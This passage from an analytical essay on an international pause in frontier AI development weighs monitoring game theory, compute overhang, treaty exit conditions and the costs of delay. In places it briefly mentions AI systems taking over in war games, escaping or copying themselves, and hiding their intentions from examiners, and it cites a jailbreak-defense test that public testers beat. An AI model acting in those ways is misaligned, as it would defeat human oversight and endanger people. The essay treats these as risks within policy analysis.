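The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. As a simplified example, suppose the follower is 60 points behind on some scale of capability and gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. The leader also gains 10 points a month, so it stays six months ahead. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after about 12 months rather than six, because it has less and less left to copy. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, here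 8/60, or about 13%. After six months the gap is 19 points and diffusion adds only 2.5 points a month.

The formula for this simplified case is

*T* = ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*

where *T* is the catch-up time in months, *G* is the gap when the leader halts, *a* is the follower's own progress per month, and *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. With the numbers above, *T* is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12.

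In Gan's full model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower's own research accelerates as its compute and capability grow. The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption rather than a finding about China. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how strong diffusion must be to make them consistent.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but in the model, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to use. It would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it began on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The response window is this catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart its own research.

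### The price of deterrence

Gan then examines whether governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the worked example, each country scores 2.5 from a joint pause, 1.0 from a race, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 0.6 from pausing while the other cheats. These scores create a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race.

If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both end up in a race, which gives the cheater 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let *p* be the chance of timely discovery. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 2.5 ≥ 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be about 32% or more.

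The amount of monitoring needed to deter cheating depends on the response window. If inspectors would find evidence of cheating an average of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For a 32% chance, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27*m*. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing jointly instead of racing, so cooperation can last only while the required monitoring costs each country no more than that.

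| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The net gain from the pause falls to zero at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause for either country. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably.

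| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

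Safety research helps in this model by making the joint pause more valuable. Gan assumes that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%, which raises each country's score for pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring worth paying more for. The 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring is partly a result of the example's setup, in which the countries have agreed to a 36-month pause. By month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. Without an end date, cooperation could last somewhat longer, but the window would keep shrinking.

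These dates all depend on illustrative inputs. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The direction of each effect is more informative than the months in the table.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but it would hardly reassure a government worried about its survival, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating.

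The threat to restart may also be empty. In the game, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of the same race, which uses the AI Futures Project's more pessimistic estimates, the chance is 80%. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to join the race, and a rival who knew this would have no reason to comply. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. With the simulation's risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Threatening to restart may therefore be a weaker deterrent for governments that see a race as more dangerous.

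In other respects the example is too pessimistic. Gan's cheater secretly runs its whole national program, including the chips in declared data centers that inspectors would be watching. If inspectors instead confined the cheater to the 1.5% of its chips they had failed to find, its own research would run at about 12% of its former speed under the square-root rule. In the simplified example above, catching up would take about 26 months instead of 12, even if the cheater could still copy the leader as easily as before.

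In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the halted leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches the end of the model's scale first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. An indefinite pause has no scheduled restart, so a leader that missed the cheating could keep waiting while the follower pulled further ahead.

An indefinite pause that limits only training is unstable, because the model's response window eventually shrinks to zero if compute keeps growing and nothing else changes. If compute stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months, apart from the effect of better algorithms. Secrecy would also help, since halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time by 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months. This comparison relies on Gan's assumption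 that the follower mostly copies, and would differ for a rival with strong research of its own.

### Arms control agreements that lapsed

In Gan's model, governments never change their minds about how much a pause is worth to them, but real governments do. Astral Codex Ten points to two recent failures of nuclear agreements. START and its successor, New START, limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear program lasted only about two years before the United States withdrew.

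The Iran agreement resembled Gan's model in that its negotiators tried to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond. Better monitoring would not have saved the agreement, because international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when a new US president pulled out.

These precedents are less discouraging than they look. The START treaties lasted far longer than the ten years many AI pause plans require, and the two rivals accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Both examples also come from a list of failures. The Montreal Protocol, which Gan mentions, is still in force, and under it nearly every country phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But companies had substitutes for those chemicals, and no country expected to dominate the world by making more of them.

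NIPP, a US defense policy institute, argues that the analogy with arms control is mistaken because governments can count and cap a class of weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on a country's industrial base. It adds that China, which is behind, benefits if everyone else slows down while it speeds up, and compares this to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct in arms control. The argument is strong against a slowdown that relies on promises, but weaker against an agreement that counts chips, because much of the industrial base for AI consists of large data centers and a few factories that inspectors can visit.

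Current relations between the nuclear powers give little reason for optimism, though. The United States and China would both have to sustain an AI pause, and they have no agreement limiting their nuclear arsenals. Before the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warned that the US missile defense project Golden Dome could fuel a new arms race.

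Even a modest yearly risk of collapse adds up. If a pause had a 10% chance of breaking down each year (an invented figure), it would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. For at least even odds of lasting 25 years, the yearly risk could be no more than about 2.7%. A ten-year pause would have to survive at least two US presidential elections, any of which could elect a president who had campaigned against it. Collapse could also be much faster than in nuclear arms control, where a country that leaves a treaty needs years to build more missiles.

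### Plan A and Plan S

*AI 2040* predicts that a deal would eventually fail and proposes using the time before then. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that its team believes people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it. According to the launch post, the recommended course, Plan A, moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, just before AI research would have become fully automated. They halt development for about six months while inspectors set up their equipment. AI then improves at a controlled speed, mostly because companies build more chips, while the governments hold back new algorithms. In the mid-2030s both countries pause again when they reach what the team calls top-expert-dominating AI, meaning systems that outperform the best human experts but people can still control. Huge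 numbers of these systems work on alignment until 2040, when the governments judge it safe to continue.

Even during the slowdown, the scenario has the economy roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans still holding paid jobs by 2036–37. Plan A could also lead to an indefinite pause, because its second halt lasts until alignment is solved. That pause would start with much more capable AI systems and far more chips than a pause beginning today.

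Plan S, which would shut down frontier AI development altogether, is the closest of the team's alternatives to an indefinite pause. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he prefers Plan A mainly because a shutdown probably would not last, and development would resume at full speed once it collapsed. Under Plan A, more capable AI systems would have been helping with safety research in the meantime. He added that the legal projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of any covert project, and that people would get most of AI's economic benefits without waiting for superintelligence.

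However, Plan A requires far better judgment from governments, because regulators would have to decide repeatedly whether the next increase in capability was safe. Kokotajlo says his team's greatest worry is that regulators would approve something dangerous, and he says anyone very afraid of this should choose Plan S. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A. He also says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that governments could make agreements that stay stable for decades. In the comments on its launch post, the AI Futures Project calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

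The choice therefore depends on whether the agreement is more likely to collapse than regulators are to make a mistake. At the invented 10% yearly risk of collapse, a shutdown meant to last 25 years would have only a 7% chance of doing so, and Plan A's hurry makes sense. If the yearly risk were 1%, the chance would be 78%, and it would be hard to justify training systems as capable as the best human experts before anyone knew how to align them reliably.

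Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 war games, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. Around ten began with the United States and China already agreeing in principle to something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. Roughly twice, governments severely restricted compute without making research transparent, and made little progress on alignment. A new US administration then ended the restrictions, and companies rushed to build a superintelligence, which took over. The participants improvised these stories and already worry about AI, so the games are poor evidence of how likely each outcome is. But they suggest that a pause could fail even if nobody cheats, because it gives the next government no reason to keep it.

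### Stockpiled chips

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A's growing stock of chips could make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous than having no deal. He compares it to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

On Davidson's reading of the plan, the world's compute increases about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could then take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

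The square-root rule is milder, since ten times the compute makes research only 3.2 times as fast. But even under that rule, a year's progress would take about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take a fixed amount of time. Extra chips won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. Fitting a year's progress into a day would mean avoiding nearly all such delays, so the most extreme speedup estimates are probably too high. But even a few weeks would leave governments very little time to react.

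The overhang would also make the deal less stable while it lasted. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within days would be tempted to move first. By the 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try. They would also have ready-made algorithms, because Plan A requires companies to publish new methods, even those that regulators forbid them to use.

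How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of causing human extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could make a fairly safe future dangerous.

The AI Futures Project proposes destroying all the compute built after the deal if the deal breaks down, which would return the world to roughly the amount of compute it had before. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction. American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and vice versa. Each country would also build its new data centers where the other could seize them without attacking its rival's home territory. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia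 and China builds in Canada.

Davidson doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the chips within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here the same fear would discourage the honest country from punishing the cheater, since it would lose its own data centers in return. The honest country would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since Davidson calculates that destroying the new chips would reduce its compute from about half of the US total to a tenth of it, because the United States owned so much more before the deal.

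Kokotajlo replies that the losses should be enormous, so that countries carry out the threat only against something they fear even more. He concedes that if the danger looked moderate, they might back down and let the cheater continue. He thinks the world would still be better off than in an unrestrained race, because it would have gained several years of slower progress and public scrutiny. This is a reasonable defense of Plan A as a whole, but in making it he largely accepts Davidson's point about the threat. The threat of destruction would be least credible when governments disagreed about how dangerous a new system was.

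Davidson leans toward the opposite arrangement, which bans new chips and chip factories and lets AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, everyone would need years to build up their compute. A government could also change course more easily, because permitting new data centers later is simpler than demolishing existing ones. A reader of the launch post estimated that a similar plan that heavily restricts the supply of compute would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures.

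Kokotajlo says he would be happy with that version but sees drawbacks. An algorithm can't be uninvented the way a chip can be destroyed. He suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger numbers of familiar ones are. Extra compute could also help with safety, for instance by offsetting the loss if the only reliable way to align a system made it ten times less efficient. Davidson acknowledges that leaks to covert projects are a problem.

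An indefinite pause could stop progress in both training chips and algorithms, which would avoid having to choose between them. With no frontier models in training, there would be much less use for new versions of either. The economy would grow more slowly, people would go without cheaper AI services, and governments would have to enforce limits on both chips and research. But if the pause collapsed, the world would be close to where it was when the pause began.

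### The cost of starting late

The same pressures can make a pause harder to begin. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to try. He sorts them into failures to control hardware, the erosion of limits on training, the creation of dangerous models, and political obstacles. He also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

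| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that make training limits obsolete; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive and spread without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; chip production in many more places; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; a more divided world |
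| Possible | Tampering with monitoring devices; lobbying by AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

The most important boundary in Barnett's account is the training of the first catastrophically dangerous model. He includes any model that can do enough AI research to build a dangerous successor, even if it could not cause a disaster itself. Training such a model might take 100,000 processors, but running it might take only a few. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. A government could delete every copy it knew about and still be unable to prove to a rival that none was left. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control what people did with small groups of chips all over the world, as well as large training runs.

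Several other factors combine to make this worse. Chip smuggling is a limited problem as long as training a dangerous model takes a vast data center, but it becomes serious once better algorithms let a small group train one. People who rely on AI at work and at home may oppose a pause, though less strongly if existing models kept running. A war between the United States and China could rule out joint inspections for years.

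Barnett's ratings are judgments, and he works for an institute that wants governments to halt development, so he has reason to stress urgency. His "possible" category also offers limited reassurance. Governments could in principle agree at any time to inspections they had refused, but nobody has revived New START or the Iran agreement. His argument about copying is much harder to dispute, because it follows from the small size of the weights and the way companies already train models.

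Barnett also warns that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to test whether a model can build a dangerous successor. The point of no return would pass without warning, so he recommends that governments start tracking chips and developing monitoring equipment now, before they decide whether to pause. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before the deal in *AI 2040* would begin.

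## How a pause would end, or fail to end

A pause can collapse because someone cheats, algorithms improve or a new president withdraws. The parties can also end it deliberately if they decide that the danger has passed. Most supporters hope to reach that point. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually.

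Past treaties give little guidance on when to end a pause. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich looked for exit conditions in agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set criteria for declaring its purpose achieved, and they mostly explain how an unhappy member can leave.

### Seven ways out

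Finke starts from a limit on training compute like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, signed by China and the NATO countries. The parties would relax the pause in steps by raising the limit. Finke judges each possible exit condition on four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the parties can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy its letter and opponents of AI try to keep it out of reach.
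- **Sovereignty:** a country keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks the criteria in that order, assuming governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments, presumably including the Trump administration, would care relatively more about the last three. The table gives Finke's ratings.

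| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
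| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A treaty with no exit condition could still end if all its members agreed. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country usually can't leave such a treaty alone, although a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances may excuse it. Finke thinks a country outside the treaty that was about to overtake its members might count. (Finke's table rates the precedent for this option as medium, but the text calls it low.)

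A fixed term would give a pause a clear expiry date, but that date wouldn't depend on how dangerous frontier AI development was at the time. Companies that expected the pause to expire would spend its last year preparing to resume development as fast as possible. The pause could also be extended past its expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

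A pause could be set to end when accidents and misuse became rare enough, which could be measured because existing models would stay in service. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But a good safety record for today's models would be weak evidence about much more capable ones, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause incidents deliberately. The pause could instead end once a global development project was set up, which would at least remove the pressure to race. But the project would need extraordinary cooperation, and any country whose membership was required could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

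Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Preparedness covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks or mass unemployment, but choosing a test for it is difficult. Governments could ask a council of experts whether ending the pause would substantially raise the chance of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. Finke expects governments to resist handing the decision to a council that might weigh the dangers differently or be more cautious than they are.

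The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether anyone has solved a set list of mathematical problems. The solutions would allow developers to prove that a system meets its safety requirements. AI systems have become very good at proofs, so existing models might solve these problems during a pause, and computers could check the results. People would still have to state in mathematical terms what a safe system must never do, and if they got this wrong, even a correct proof would not show that the system is safe.

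Another option is to test a system by paying people to attack it. Finke cites a 2025 test of a defense against jailbreaks, in which no tester got harmful answers to all ten questions in about 3,000 hours of attempts. When the developers opened a later version of the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have lifted its pause too early. Finke also suggests requiring researchers to explain a capable model's outputs completely in terms of concepts they understand, but nobody has turned that goal into an agreed test.

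### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke recommends combining several of these options. The pause would run for five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. The proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, the limits would come first, and the research would determine when to relax them.

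A country could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, after falling far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data center for them. Members would need to be free to respond before the data center was finished. The fastest planned construction time for a frontier data center of about one gigawatt is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four, so Finke chose four. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28% had shorter notice periods.

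This calculation assumes a limit near the size of a current frontier training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower limit, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about three weeks. A country could install that many chips in an existing building, so four months would be far too slow. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

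Scher and colleagues designed their withdrawal clause to protect the countries that stay. Before leaving, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, force.

The two proposals also have opposite defaults. Finke's pause ends after five years unless the parties agree to prolong it, so a government that wants to resume development can refuse to extend it. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. It provides for a review every three years, but weakening its main limits requires consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the pause in force by itself. When the parties disagree, the default will matter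 more than the wording of the exit condition.

### Temporary bans that stayed

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that a pause would probably be hard to lift. (Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window* and wants a halt, is a different researcher.) Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50% chance that governments would impose legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no predictable end. A government might intend an indefinite pause from the start, keep extending a temporary one, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI.

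Barnett divided past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. He added Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power as an example of a short pause that grew longer. The history does not fit neatly into these two groups.

| Moratorium | Barnett's reading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Soon lifted | Scientists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar in 1975 and resumed |
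| Genetic screening, 2013 | Soon lifted | US regulators stopped 23andMe's health reports, then began approving individual tests in 2015 |
| Gain-of-function research on viruses, 2014 | Soon lifted | The US government withheld funding for three years, then introduced case-by-case review |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Became a lasting ban | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned tests except underground |
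| Human cloning and inherited gene editing | Became a lasting ban | Many countries still forbid them |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Temporary, then extended | A three-month moratorium led to a full phase-out, but a 2002 law had already ordered one |

The nuclear test moratorium collapsed before a treaty was reached, and the treaty left the nuclear powers a way to keep testing. Germany's moratorium revived a policy that already had strong support. Neither is a clear example of a temporary measure becoming permanent through inertia. Cloning and gene editing are better evidence for Barnett's view, though many people have moral objections to them that better safety would not remove.

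In the three cases that ended soon, regulators or scientists found an acceptable way to do the work, such as containment rules or approving one test at a time. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit this pattern, because the company knew which security flaws to fix. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for superintelligence. Barnett points out that an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so if governments demanded proof of safety, developers might be unable to provide it for decades or even centuries.

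A pause could also prolong itself, because governments would have more reason to keep waiting as the compute overhang grew. People who feared for their jobs or preferred the world as it was could defend the ban after the original danger had gone.

Bostrom adds that a pause could become permanent even if governments sincerely intend to end it. They could keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, as a swimmer who fully intends to enter cold water can keep deciding to do it a minute later. This is especially likely if the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally end the delays, but an effective worldwide ban would remove it. Bostrom therefore considers an international prohibition more likely to become permanent than a pause by one leading company, which ends when a rival catches up.

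### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing surgery is also dangerous, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging, people it might have saved would die during each year of delay. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, although nobody knows how many of those deaths superintelligence could prevent, or how quickly.

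Bostrom first asks whether launching superintelligence immediately would be better than never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If aging stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years of life.

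The more useful question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting a year costs the average person about a 2.5% chance of dying. It is worthwhile roughly as long as a year's research lowers the chance of extinction by more than that. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch now. The table applies the formula to several combinations.

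| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Launching now is often better than waiting when research is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. Fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. The longest waits occur when risk is high and progress is slow or moderate, and even those are closer to a decade or two than to a century.

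Under the formula, the optimal launch date can also come while the risk is still high. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the optimal launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%. Valuing distant years less than near ones usually lengthens the wait, as does assuming that people get less from the thousandth year of life than from the fortieth. Expecting life after superintelligence to be much better tends to shorten it.

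In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research would advance fastest just after developers had a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they could then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year and then slow down. On that assumption, the best strategy is often what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

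An indefinite pause that began now would halt development well before the point at which Bostrom would pause. His late pause requires a laboratory to safely contain the most dangerous system yet built while rivals are perhaps months behind. A system can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in during testing showed. If the laboratory's system could escape or copy itself, the pause itself would be dangerous, and the extra time for research might never come.

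Preventing deaths from disease is only one of the benefits a pause would delay. Matthew Barnett writes that some economic models imply AI able to replace human labor could make people richer by several orders of magnitude. Advanced AI might also help people avoid wars, stop engineered pandemics and manage other new technologies, so a long pause could leave the world exposed to those dangers for longer. But AI might equally make weapons easier to build. Researchers could still use existing models to look for treatments during a pause, so they would give up only the further progress that newer models could bring.

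### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Barnett's most serious objection concerns the government that a long pause might create. He starts from an estimate, based on the computing done by a human brain, that about 10²⁴ operations would eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That is also the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. In 2023, that much computing cost roughly $1 million, and hardware prices had historically halved every two to three years. If a ban made computing 11 times as expensive, ordinary progress would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further.

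Enforcers would eventually have to police small groups of computers and restrict exchanges of ideas that people normally regard as free speech. A country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, so the enforcers would need enough power to stop it. Barnett concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. He worries that the habits of such a state would outlast the pause, just as decades of communist rule still influence politics in eastern Germany.

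Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to monitor chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. A private company could build a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, which might leave one to ten people in control of unrivaled economic and military power. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research without becoming totalitarian. Narrow legal authority, shared international control and openness about how officials use their powers could reduce the danger.

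The strength of each side's argument changes with time. In the early years of a pause, officials would mostly inspect data centers and chip factories, which resembles nuclear regulation much more than a police state. If dangerous training became possible on home computers, Barnett's description would fit better. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. A treaty could therefore state in advance which kinds of surveillance it will never permit. If the parties could no longer enforce the pause within those limits, they would have to reconsider it, even if the danger from AI had not fallen.

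### Stopping without a plan for restarting

David Krueger, who helped to design the hardwired pause, thinks people can decide later how it should end. When a house is on fire, he argues, the owner should put out the flames before deciding whether to light the stove again. He wants the public to decide what comes next, which will take time because many people still know little about AI. He is less interested in technical research during the pause than in new rights, such as a right to speak to a person when dealing with a large company, and better ways of making collective decisions.

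Krueger makes an exception if uncertainty about the ending would prevent a pause from starting, which may be the most important case. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement on an ending as a barrier to a treaty, and a government is unlikely to give up a profitable technology without asking for how long. Unlike putting out a fire, a pause also requires daily enforcement, and the institutions governments build for this will influence the later decision about ending it. Governments don't need a complete plan before a pause starts, but they do need rules on who can end it and what happens if they disagree.

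Scher and colleagues argue for being able to sustain a pause for decades, because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, or it might leave the main problem unsolved. Leaders who prepare for a long pause can end it early if alignment turns out to be easy, but those who prepare for a short one may have to negotiate again while companies are already training models if it turns out to be hard. The argument is sound as long as governments would end the pause early, which Barnett doubts.

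The proposed exit conditions make an early end to the pause less likely. The four main ones are a record of solving alignment problems over many years, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global development project. Leaders might also require solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. If each of the four main conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting all four would be only 24%. Each condition is reasonable, but a treaty that requires all of them could easily last for generations.

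### Facts and values

Much of this dispute is over factual questions that evidence could in principle settle, such as how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, how fast safety research could reduce that risk without new frontier models, and whether governments would give up emergency powers. The answers can greatly change how long it is best to wait, even for people with the same values. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, raising the initial risk from 10% to 50% lengthens the best wait from nothing to more than nine years.

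Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people alive today. Barnett recounts that in a paper published more than 20 years earlier, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. The results differ so widely because the earlier paper gives enormous weight to future people who will exist only if humanity survives. In a note to the online version of the 2026 paper, Bostrom says that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which timing is best overall.

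Barnett thinks the earlier argument gives too little weight to living people, who can't simply be replaced, and too readily assumes that a civilization delayed for a very long time would turn out equally good. Many people mix the two views, caring about their grandchildren but not giving equal weight to everyone who might live in a million years.

Even people alive today have different interests in when AI is launched. An 80-year-old or a seriously ill person has less to lose from an early launch, and less time to wait for a safer one, than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favors speed, because they include many people who are old, sick or poor. Anyone who thinks a life is essentially complete at 70 would give more weight to the young and favor a longer wait.

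Age alone doesn't determine whether someone favors acceleration, though. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he fears that the AI race could kill him before he turns 65, so he can oppose acceleration out of self-interest as well as concern for later generations.

People who care mainly about future generations have reason to accept a very long pause, but they also have the most to lose if it never ends. A world that permanently gave up advanced AI might remain vulnerable to other disasters and never achieve most of what it could have. Barnett doesn't find that outcome particularly plausible, but he points out that it would be an existential catastrophe by the standards of many pause supporters.

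## What the time and money would buy

A pause makes later AI systems safer only if people use the time to learn something that applies to those systems. How much they would learn depends on how productive safety research is, when the pause starts, and how many people and chips are available. Bostrom's timing formula treats the pace of research as a given. Li Gan, who calculated how fast the response window shrinks, has linked the pace of research to compute, so a year of pause can be compared with a bigger safety budget.

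### A year of research as a number

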